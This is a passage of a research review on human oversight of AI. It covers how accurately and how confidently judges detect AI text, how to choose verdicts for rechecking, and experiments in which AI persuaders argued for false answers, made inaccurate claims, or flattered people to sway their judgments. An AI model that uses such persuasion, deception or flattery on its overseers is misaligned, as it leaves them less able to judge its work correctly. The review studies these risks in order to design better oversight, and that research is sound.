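A mixed panel can avoid much of this loss. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports the highest majority-vote accuracy for panels that combined the leading models with openly available ones. Russell and colleagues' human experts also looked for different things. One noticed that GPT-4o and Claude kept naming people Emily or Sarah, another checked whether quotations sounded natural, and another considered how the article flowed. If their errors had been completely independent, we would expect between one and two wrong majority verdicts in 300, given their individual hit and false-alarm rates. They made one, which is too few to rule out some shared errors, but this panel seems to have gained nearly all the accuracy that voting can add.

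The variety also protected the panel when Expert 3 failed, because the other four didn't rely on informality as a sign of a human writer. Giving more weight to judges with better records, which panels that judge debates could also do, wouldn't have provided the same protection. Expert 3 had been right 96% of the time on the first three sets, so would have had more influence than Experts 2 and 4 when the panel started judging o1-pro's articles.

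## Measuring whether judges know when they are right

A panel needs several verdicts on every item. Fewer verdicts are needed if one person judges everything and passes only the doubtful items to a better judge. This works if the first judge tends to doubt the verdicts they get wrong, which experimenters can test by asking judges how sure they are of each verdict.

### Overconfidence and resolution

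A judge is perfectly calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy. In an example from *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how people assess their own work with AI, someone perfectly calibrated is right about 70% of the time when they report 70% confidence.

The usual summary of how far someone falls short of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). As *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) explains, researchers group verdicts by stated confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are right:

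ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total number of verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, 40 with 90% confidence and 60 with 60% confidence. If 45% of the first group and 60% of the second are right, the ECE is 0.4 × |0.45 − 0.90| + 0.6 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.18.

This judge is overconfident on average, with a mean confidence of 72% and an accuracy of 54%. Its confident verdicts are also less accurate than its unsure ones, which is a worse problem and one that the ECE doesn't measure. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) measures this separately as resolution, the average confidence on right verdicts minus the average confidence on wrong ones. Our judge's average confidence is 70% on right verdicts and 74% on wrong ones, so its resolution is −4 points.

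Someone can do very badly on one measure and very well on the other. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical participant who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person is hugely overconfident, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could pick out every error. Conversely, a judge who reports 55% confidence every time and is right 55% of the time has an ECE of zero, but their confidence doesn't help anyone decide which verdicts to check.

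### When the most confident verdicts are the worst

Some of the clearest evidence about text comes from *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), in which 254 Czech speakers compared human writing with GPT-4o's. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of a Czech text and had it continue in the same style. They then paired about 100 words of the continuation with about 100 words of what the human author had written next, making 672 pairs across genres including fiction and blogs.

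Each participant judged 17 random pairs of texts. For each pair, they said which text was easier to read, which one a human had written, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7. Some participants, chosen at random, learned the right answer after every pair and saw their success rate so far. The others saw only their overall results at the end.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
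| Share of verdicts that were right | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| 95% interval | 52.0% to 58.7% | 62.4% to 67.8% |
| Average confidence | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Change in the odds of being right, per extra point of confidence | −13% | +9% (not significant) |
| Change in the odds of being right, per trial | −1% (not significant) | +5% |

Average confidence was about the same in both groups, even though one group was ten points more accurate. Without feedback, people were less accurate the more confident they felt. When they gave the highest confidence rating, they were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance.

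Participants without feedback tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. This rule was usually wrong, because they found GPT-4o's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Their odds of being right were about eight times as high when the human text seemed more readable as when GPT-4o's did. They also expected AI to write like an official or a scientist, in static, carefully prepared prose, which helped only when GPT-4o wrote that way. If judges feel surest when a text strongly fits their rule, a wrong rule would make them both confident and wrong. That would explain why confidence and accuracy moved in opposite directions, though the experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

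Feedback weakened these habits even though nobody told participants what to look for. The eightfold difference fell to about three-and-a-half-fold, and most effects of style disappeared. Nobody in the feedback group was wrong on nearly everything, but a few people in the group without feedback were, presumably because they never learned that their strategy was backwards.

Milička and colleagues conclude that people with feedback were confident mainly when they were right, but the 9% rise in their odds of being right per point of confidence could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The evidence that people with and without feedback differed is stronger. Given the reported margins of error, a gap this large between the two groups' slopes would arise by chance only once or twice in a thousand experiments. So feedback very probably stopped confidence from being misleading, and may also have made it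 useful.

Jakesch and colleagues' readers also got feedback, but it didn't help them. They judged one profile at a time, whereas the Czech participants saw a labelled human text and a labelled AI text side by side after every verdict. Seeing both together may make the differences easier to learn. Milička and colleagues point out that the earlier study gives few details about its feedback.

Feedback may also improve accuracy without eliminating overconfidence. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 videos from each of two collections. Half were deepfakes, videos with an AI-altered face or voice. Participants learned the answer after each video and later judged the same videos again. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on one collection and from 60% to 68% on the other. These gains are small given that participants had already seen every answer,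 and some of the improvement may come from remembering particular videos. Their confidence still exceeded their accuracy by about 12 points, but they reported it only once, at the end, so the experiment can show average overconfidence but not whether people were more confident when they were right.

### Why overseers rarely get feedback

Milička and colleagues explain that people misjudge how well they can recognise AI text because hardly anyone has taken a proper test of this ability, so nothing corrects their impression. They contrast this with swimming, where people who have never learned generally know that they can't do it. Using AI doesn't test the ability to recognise its text either. In both of the study's groups, people who often used language models were no more accurate than people who didn't.

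Most overseers are in the same position. A rater picks the better of two answers and moves on to the next pair without learning whether the choice was right. A reviewer who approves faulty work may hear about it months later or not at all, and one who rejects sound work will probably never find out. Feedback also requires somebody who already knows the right verdict. An organisation can mix items with known answers into the work, but this takes reviewers' time and works only if those items resemble the real ones.

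Without correction, people can remain confident even when they have little skill. Russell and colleagues' non-experts were highly confident, although they flagged human articles as AI almost as often as they flagged AI ones. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), on synthetic voices in phone scams, people identified only 37.5% of clips correctly, yet 47% of participants said they were "very confident" in at least five of their verdicts. The AI voices were designed to copy the features that listeners associate with a human speaker, so listeners had what felt like good reasons for their verdicts.

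### Confidence that tracks accuracy

Confidence was much more useful in an experiment with photographs. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real pictures of the sort people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as spoiled food, dented cars and receipts. Six image generators made a synthetic version of each. The 136 participants, who had no forensic training, each judged ten real and ten synthetic images and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They could also answer "unsure", which they did 5% of the time.

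When participants committed to an answer, they were right 64.8% of the time. Their accuracy rose from about 30% at confidence level 2 to 82% at level 7. The 30% is odd, since guessing should produce about 50%, and it may come from a small number of verdicts. The overall trend is still the opposite of the one among Czech readers without feedback.

To calculate the ECE, Tan and colleagues converted each rating c into a probability of being right:

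p = 0.5 + (c − 1)/12

A rating of 1 means 50%, a guess, and a rating of 7 means certainty. The average rating was 5.18, or about 85%, so participants were overconfident by about 20 points. The ECE was also 0.20. Substantial underconfidence at some levels would have made the ECE larger than the overall gap, so participants must have been overconfident at almost every level. Even when they said they were completely certain, they were wrong 18% of the time.

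Tan and colleagues call this confidence "well-calibrated", which is too generous. The participants' expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than that of every AI model tested, but 20 points is still a large gap. The participants did have good resolution, which is more useful than calibration for deciding which verdicts to check.

Quick verdicts were also right more often. The fastest fifth, with a median of 12 seconds, were right 72% of the time, compared with 61% for the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. But using speed as a substitute for confidence would be risky when people are judging text. Milička and colleagues' participants also answered faster when they felt sure, whether or not their confidence was misleading, and speed had no clear relationship with accuracy in either group.

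### Whether the difference is between images and text

Two other recent experiments on text give little reason to trust confidence. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, had eight urologists, seven of them still in training, read 60 abstracts describing 15 published studies. Each study had its original abstract and one each by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The urologists recognised 49% of the AI abstracts and wrongly flagged 38% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 0.3. Their confidence did not predict whether they were right:

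| Confidence | Verdicts | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not confident at all) | 9 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 62 | 58.1% |
| 3 | 133 | 49.6% |
| 4 | 203 | 49.8% |
| 5 (extremely confident) | 59 | 61.0% |

The 61% at the top might reflect some self-knowledge, but it comes from 59 verdicts by eight people and could easily be luck. Hack and colleagues cite a very similar experiment with ear, nose and throat abstracts, in which confidence was equally uninformative.

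A convincing AI text may make readers more confident in a wrong verdict. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* reports that 403 Japanese readers judged eight comments on government policy, seven by AI models and one by a person. They thought the comment by OpenAI's o1 was human 59% of the time, compared with 45% for the real human comment. They also gave higher confidence ratings for o1's comment than for GPT-4o's, which fooled fewer of them. But each model contributed only one comment, so the result may reflect that comment more than o1 in general.

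Text itself can't be the whole explanation, because confidence is a good guide to accuracy in some judgements about text. Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, asked 503 people whether news headlines were accurate. The surer people were of a particular verdict, the more likely it was to be right, and a second study of 498 people found the same. Judging whether a headline is accurate is closer to an overseer's task than guessing who wrote an abstract.

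The quality of the evidence that makes people feel sure may matter more. People judging a headline can draw on what they know about the world, and an impossible shadow in a photograph is a real sign that something is wrong. Readers looking for AI text often rely on signs, such as readability, that point to the wrong answer. On this explanation, whether confidence is useful or misleading depends on whether people follow a good rule or a bad one. The Czech experiment supports this, since feedback weakened the bad rules and the inverse relationship disappeared.

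The mix of easy and hard items could also explain the difference. Tan and colleagues' participants caught 93% and 83% of the images from the two weakest generators, but only 49% to 62% from the other four. If people felt sure when they saw obvious flaws, the easy images alone could make confidence look informative, even if it were useless on the hard images that a competent forger would submit. Separate results for each generator would settle this. The Czech texts all came from one model with one prompt, so they probably had fewer obvious giveaways.

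Confidence in a particular verdict is also different from confidence in oneself. In Banerjee and colleagues' first study, people with more general self-confidence were worse at judging headlines, though this was less consistent in the second study. But *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* reports that, among 1,667 people judging AI portraits, those who rated their own detection ability more highly tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.38. Such self-ratings could help an organisation decide whom to test first, but they wouldn't show which of a person's verdicts need checking.

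### Choosing what gets a second look

A judge's confidence can mislead an organisation that trusts it without testing it, as happens with the judge who gave 40 confident and 60 unsure verdicts. That judge got 22 of the confident verdicts wrong (55%) and 24 of the unsure ones (40%), making 46 errors in all. Suppose an expert who makes no mistakes has time to recheck 60 of the verdicts.

| Verdicts sent to the expert | Errors removed | Errors left |
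|---|---|---|
| The 60 unsure ones | 24 | 22 |
| 60 chosen at random | about 28 | about 18 |
| The 40 confident ones and 20 unsure ones | 30 | 16 |

Sending the expert the unsure verdicts is the worst of these options, even though it seems like common sense. The expert corrects every error in the verdicts they see, so choosing by doubt beats choosing at random only if unsure verdicts are wrong more often than confident ones. The ranking would be the same with a less reliable expert. If the expert got 10% of items wrong, whichever ones they saw, each option would leave six more errors.

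Rechecking the urologists' 204 verdicts with a confidence of 3 or less would catch 96 errors, almost the same as the roughly 97 that rechecking 204 of their verdicts at random would catch.

Average overconfidence does no harm if the organisation refers the least confident verdicts, because a judge who adds 20 points to every rating still puts them in the same order. But if the rule is a fixed cut-off, such as "refer anything you are less than 80% sure of", an overconfident judge will refer too few verdicts.

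Even knowing exactly which verdicts are guesses is of limited help to a judge with little skill. Suppose a judge choosing between two answers knows the right one for 8 items out of 100 and guesses on the other 92. About half the guesses will be right, so the judge is right about 54% of the time. Sending 60 of the guesses to the expert removes about 30 errors, while sending 60 verdicts chosen at random removes about 28. Removing every error would mean sending all 92 guesses. A judge who knows 60 answers and guesses 40 is right about 80% of the time. Sending those 40 guesses would remove all 20 or so errors, while sending 40 verdicts at random would remove only about 8. A weak judge who asks for help can therefore be safe, but the expert will have to judge most of the items.

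An organisation should therefore check that confidence predicts accuracy before using it to decide what gets a second look. A quick trial won't be enough, because a 15-point gap in accuracy between 40 confident and 60 unsure verdicts, as in the example, could easily arise by chance. Detecting a true gap of that size four times out of five takes about 170 verdicts of each kind, and more if each judge gives many of them. The trial should use the same kind of judgement and the same AI systems as the real work, because people may know when they are right about a headline but not about an abstract. Confidence in verdicts on debates would need a separate trial.

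Until there is such evidence, rechecking a random sample of verdicts is safer. The expert's corrections then also show how often the confident verdicts are wrong, which rechecking only the doubtful ones would not reveal.

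## Testing whether arguments move judges towards the truth

An AI system can argue for its answers, and its arguments may change both an overseer's verdict and how sure they feel. These arguments help only if those for right answers are more convincing than those for wrong ones.

### Measuring a change of mind

Most persuasion experiments ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after someone argues for it. Ratings can change for other reasons, so researchers compare the change with that of a control group that talked about something else. If agreement rises by 12 points after the argument and by 2 points in the control group, the persuader moved people by 10 points. When a question has only two answers, researchers can count how often people end up with the answer the persuader argued for.

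Neither measure shows whether people moved towards the truth. Many of these experiments concern government policies, where there is no agreed right answer. A test of overseers needs questions with known answers, as Irving and Askell called for, and a persuader who argues for the true answer on some questions and the false answer on others.

Suppose a careful overseer accepts 90% of arguments for right answers and 20% of arguments for wrong ones, while a credulous one accepts 90% of both. If the AI argues for the right answer half the time, the careful overseer gives the right verdict 85% of the time and the credulous one 50%. In an experiment where the persuader always argued for the truth, both would score 90%.

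### Contests over political opinions

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, one side had personal information about its opponent. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between humans (95% interval 26% to 161%). Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human in about 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

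The paper originally reported that personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues changed the p-value for that comparison from 0.04 to 0.07. The experiment was also fairly small. An earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported 820 people and 150 debates per condition. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 with personal information could be more persuasive than ordinary people, but weaker evidence that the information was why.

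A much larger study suggests that personal information matters little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Tailoring the arguments to the person moved people only about 0.4 points further. Telling the model to use facts and evidence made more difference, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

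The instruction to use facts also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. An AI with web search checked the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. With the instruction, the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent the reply it picked. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

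Models seem to persuade people by making many claims, and they probably make more mistakes when they try to make more of them. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against skilled persuaders. In their experiments on political attitudes, AI moved people by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen online workers, 7.2 for the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 6.9 for professional fundraisers. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, achieved 8.3 points, although they had helped to choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. After practising against the AI and seeing what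 it would have said in their place, 43 of them reached 9.7, an improvement that could be due to chance.

The AI's main advantage was probably how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

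People in these conversations were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. An organisation could make an AI less persuasive by capping the length of its arguments, but this experiment doesn't show that the cap would make an overseer more accurate.

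The effect of AI on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the next five to ten months. This decline is somewhat reassuring for politics, but not for oversight, because people there usually act on a verdict soon after giving it.

### Questions with right and wrong answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025; also cited as Schoenegger et al.) tested persuasion on questions with right answers. Their 1,242 participants included 888 quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers to ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted during each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer on each question. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human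 or an AI and might not be helpful.

| | Right when the persuader argued for the truth | Right when the persuader argued for a falsehood | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude was better than the human persuaders at leading people both to the right answer and away from it. Since each persuader argued for the right answer about half the time, the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

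Signal detection theory gives the same result. We count rejecting an argument for a false answer as a hit, and rejecting an argument for a true answer as a false alarm. These averages then give a sensitivity (d′) of 1.09 with a human persuader and 1.06 with Claude. People working alone would also score 1.06 if we counted choosing against a randomly assigned answer as rejecting it. The criterion, which is higher when people are more reluctant to reject arguments, was 0.23 with a human persuader and 0.40 with Claude, compared with 0 for people working alone. Persuasion therefore made people more willing to accept an argument without making them better at telling true arguments from false ones.

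Liu and colleagues also report how often people followed their persuader. These figures should match the accuracy figures, but they are higher for true answers. Based on them, people did slightly better with Claude (about 71%) and with a human (about 75%) than alone. By either set of figures, the more persuasive partner was less useful when both partners argued for each side equally often.

How much a persuader helps depends on how often it is right. If people responded to Claude's arguments in the same way however often it was right, it would need to argue for the truth more than 55% of the time for them to do better than they would alone. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 replaced the forecasting questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. People were right 75.3% of the time alone, 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the truth, and 57.8% when it argued for a falsehood. On the same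 assumption, DeepSeek would need to be right more than 68% of the time to help. Part of the reason is that when people already know most of the answers, their accuracy has more room to fall than to rise.

Explanations that come with an AI's predictions can have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They didn't make people significantly more accurate, even though participants learned the right answer after every decision.

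### What people learn from an advisor's record

Overseers usually deal with the same system many times, so they might learn how far to trust its arguments, and the quiz gives some evidence that people do. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success in arguing for right answers barely changed. People who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it also followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%.

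*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this kind of learning. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the water (it falls). In most conditions, participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

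The researchers assigned the advisor an answer to argue for and allowed the AI advisors to lie. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, always wrong or right half the time. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. This let the researchers see how the advisor's record affected participants' willingness to switch to its answer.

Some people would switch even without a good argument, because they were unsure. The researchers estimated the chance of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence before the conversation. The estimate ranges from zero for someone who is certain to one half for someone who has no idea.

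The table gives the share of participants who chose the advisor's answer to the fifth question:

| | Advisor always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: AI, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: AI, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: AI, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: AI, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
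| Experiment 3: hint only, with feedback | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| Experiment 3: hint only, no feedback | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| Experiment 4: AI, with feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Experiment 4: human, with feedback | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students talked with an advisor, GPT-4.5, and learned the right answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one on which their confidence had averaged only 21%, and the advisor answered it correctly roughly half the time. The students learned something from the advisor's record, but not enough. After it had been wrong four times in a row, 61% still accepted its fifth answer, compared with about 40% expected by chance, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

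The conversations in Experiment 1 also made people much more confident without making them more accurate. Average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but didn't tell them the right answers. Nearly nine in ten then accepted the advisor's fifth answer, whether it had been right or wrong until then. Students who hadn't yet seen any record also followed the AI readily. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in an AI and lose that trust only when they learn the AI has been wrong.

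In Experiment 3, the researchers randomly decided which of 420 students would get feedback. They also made the fifth question harder for the advisor. It was now the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. An "always right" advisor was therefore right only in the first four conversations.

When students received feedback, 67% gave up a right answer to follow an advisor that had always been right before, compared with 21% when the advisor had always been wrong. The 21% was not significantly above chance. Without feedback, 48% followed the advisor that had always been wrong and 38% followed the one that had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback therefore protected students from a bad advisor, but it also made them more likely to follow a good one when it was wrong.

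Some students in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint stating the advisor's answer. Overall, 17% of them adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the advisor. The advisor's record had a similar effect on students who saw only hints, so students may have learned whether its answers were worth following, rather than building a relationship with it.

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisors, using 263 decision-makers recruited online, all of whom got feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's answer 65% of the time, including conversations in which they already agreed with the advisor. When they disagreed in the first conversation, the AI persuaded them 83% of the time and the humans 50%. A good record made the AI more persuasive but made little difference for the human advisors,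 perhaps because many of them knew too little to explain even a correct answer well.

On the fifth question in Experiment 4, the AI persuaded 78% of people when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood. Human advisors persuaded 65% and 33%, respectively. About half the participants had been right beforehand. If the advisor argued for the truth exactly half the time, about 58% would have been right after talking to the AI and 66% after talking to a human. The human advisors were less persuasive but seem to have improved accuracy more, although a gap of this size could be due to chance.

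These experiments differ from real oversight. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and they had only five short conversations. The quiz takers who became warier of Claude did have money at stake, which may be why they learned more. The advisors were also wrong on purpose, whereas most AI mistakes are probably accidental.

People couldn't tell whether an advisor was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them. After Experiment 1, those whose advisor had always been wrong thought the two explanations about equally likely. An overseer who can't tell them apart either might treat deliberate deception as a series of honest mistakes.

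### When the truth has an advantage

The four experiments had mixed results on whether arguments for the truth are more persuasive. Jones and colleagues therefore pooled the first and fifth conversations in which people disagreed with an AI. They left out Experiment 3's fifth conversations because the advisor was always wrong in them. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood.

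Most of this advantage came from people who were already confident. True arguments were only about one point more successful than false ones among people who were 50% confident at the start, but about 17 points more successful among those who were 90% confident. Confidence made people who were right harder to mislead, but made less difference to people who were wrong. It is easier to find the flaw in an argument against the right answer if you know why that answer is right.

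This is a problem for oversight, because people most need help with questions they can't answer themselves. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and even then they were wrong 45% of the time. The questions were deliberately tricky, so overseers may do better in their own field.

The advantage also depended on conversation, since a hint naming the wrong answer was about as successful as one naming the right answer, even among confident people. Having to defend an answer may force a persuader into inconsistent claims. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The right answer is day 9. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations.

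The AI conceded in 4% of all conversations, nearly always while defending a falsehood. Newer models may concede less often. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although Jones and colleagues had removed the sourdough question and some others by then. When they left concessions out of the combined results, the overall truth advantage narrowly lost significance (p = 0.053), but the link with confidence remained.

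Human persuaders had particular trouble defending answers they didn't believe. On the fifth question, people who had to argue against their original answer succeeded 74% of the time when the assigned answer was true and 26% when it was false. These results partly support Irving and Askell's worry that human debaters may be poor liars.

Even the AI's truth advantage might partly arise because the model produces better arguments for the answer it would give itself, whether or not that answer is true. If so, the advantage would shrink or reverse on questions the model gets wrong, which are the ones where an overseer matters most.

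### Whether knowing the source protects the judge

Telling people that an argument came from AI might protect them if they distrusted such arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message had a label naming an expert AI as the author, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label.

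On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but it did not significantly change their support or how accurate they thought the message was. Its effect on support compared with no label was 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0, so it could have removed at most about two of the nearly ten points. Older people were an exception, since messages with the AI label persuaded them about three points less than messages with the human label. The label called the AI an expert, and a plainer label might have a different effect.

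Other studies have found more resistance to AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments much less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, people rated an advisor as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. People may say that an AI's argument is weak and still change their minds because of it, so asking them to rate an argument is a poor substitute for measuring their beliefs before and after.

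Participants in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment weren't told whether their advisor was a human or an AI. At the end, 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 correctly said it was an AI, but 53% of those with a human advisor also said "AI", so d′, which measures how well participants told the two apart, was about 1.5.

Recognising the AI didn't stop people from following it. Among people with AI advisors, those who thought their advisor was an AI still accepted its answer to the fifth question 69% of the time. Those who took it for a human did so 89% of the time, but there were only nine of them, so the difference is very weak evidence. Among people with human advisors, those who suspected an AI were about as easy to persuade as those who didn't. The researchers asked about the source only after all five conversations, so some people may have recognised the AI late.

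These results are closer to an overseer's situation than the contests that hid the persuader's identity. They suggest that correctly telling whether an argument came from a human or an AI does little to help people then judge whether it is correct.

### Better arguments and better judges

AI persuasion can also correct mistakes. When Claude argued for the truth, quiz takers were right 12 points more often than people working alone. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. However, the 2026 study of expert persuaders cites later work by Costello and colleagues, which found that AI can also lead people to believe conspiracy theories. An overseer can therefore benefit from an AI's arguments if other evidence shows that the AI is usually right, but finding the arguments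 convincing isn't evidence of that.

Some people are also harder to persuade than others. In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. For each standard deviation above average, people were about 4 points less likely to accept the advisor's answer, so someone in the top few per cent would be about 8 points less likely to accept it than an average person. The difference is modest, and it concerns resistance to persuasion in general, so it doesn't prove that such people are better at telling true arguments from false ones.

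People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers before the conversations, but were no better at resisting the advisor. Few of them claimed advanced knowledge, so specialists might do better.

One warning sign was that the AI's odds of persuading people were about 2.5 times as high when it flattered them in its first message, even after the researchers adjusted for how people had opened the conversation. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. An organisation choosing overseers could test the effect of flattery by giving candidates true and false arguments, some with flattery and some without, and comparing how many of each they accept.

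## Deciding what carries over from judging origin to judging quality

Much of the evidence on how people judge AI text concerns origin, and it is tempting to apply it directly to oversight:

1. People can't tell AI text from human text.
2. Someone who can't tell AI text from human text can't tell good AI work from bad.
3. So people can't oversee AI.

The claim that readers can't tell human and AI texts apart is only roughly true, because lay readers usually do slightly better than chance and some experienced readers do far better.

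The inference from judging origin to judging quality is weaker. If an AI answers a legal question in exactly the words a good solicitor would have used, readers can do no better than chance at identifying the author, but a client who follows the advice is no worse off. If the AI instead copies a mistake that solicitors often make, the author is just as hard to identify, but a reader who knows the law can still reject the advice. Ramos similarly argues that checking a research paper's methods and results is the same job whoever wrote the text. An overseer also usually knows the source already.

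### People who judged both

*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 99 Polish students each read one conversation about exercise and mental health. One version was accurate, another claimed that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and a third described muscles producing electromagnetic fields that realign neural pathways. GPT-4 wrote all three at a similar length and in the same format, so style gave readers little help. Students still rated the accurate version 5.3 out of 7 for credibility, compared with 3.7 and 3.4 for the others.

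Afterwards, 62% of the students said an AI had taken part in the conversation. As a group, then, they could recognise bad advice even though more than a third failed to recognise the AI. Students who more readily admitted that their views on health might be wrong rated the pseudoscience lower, but were no better at identifying the AI.

Students who recognised the AI gave almost the same average credibility rating (4.1) as those who thought both speakers were human (4.2). Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that people judge content and source separately. But the sample was so small that a true gap of about three-quarters of a point could have gone unnoticed. Each student also gave only one verdict of each kind, far too few to measure any one student's skill.

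Hack and colleagues asked their eight urologists to identify who wrote each of 60 abstracts and to rate its quality. The urologists recognised 57% of GPT-5.5's abstracts and 40% of Claude's. They rated Claude's about as highly as the human ones, and GPT-5.5's slightly lower (3.2 against 3.5 out of 5). The model that was easiest to spot therefore also got the lowest ratings, though Hack and colleagues treat detectability and quality as separate. GPT-5.5's abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as the others, which may have made them look mechanical and also read badly.

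The urologists also barely agreed about quality. The reliability of their average rating was 0.25, which implies a correlation of about 0.04 between one urologist's ratings and another's. When ratings are this inconsistent, it's hard to tell whether they are related to anything else.

When people guess the author and rate the work together, each answer can also affect the other. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, participants rated replies by therapists and by ChatGPT and said who they thought had written each one. These were the average ratings:

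| Believed author | Replies by ChatGPT | Replies by therapists |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 30.0 | 28.8 |
| ChatGPT | 25.5 | 22.7 |

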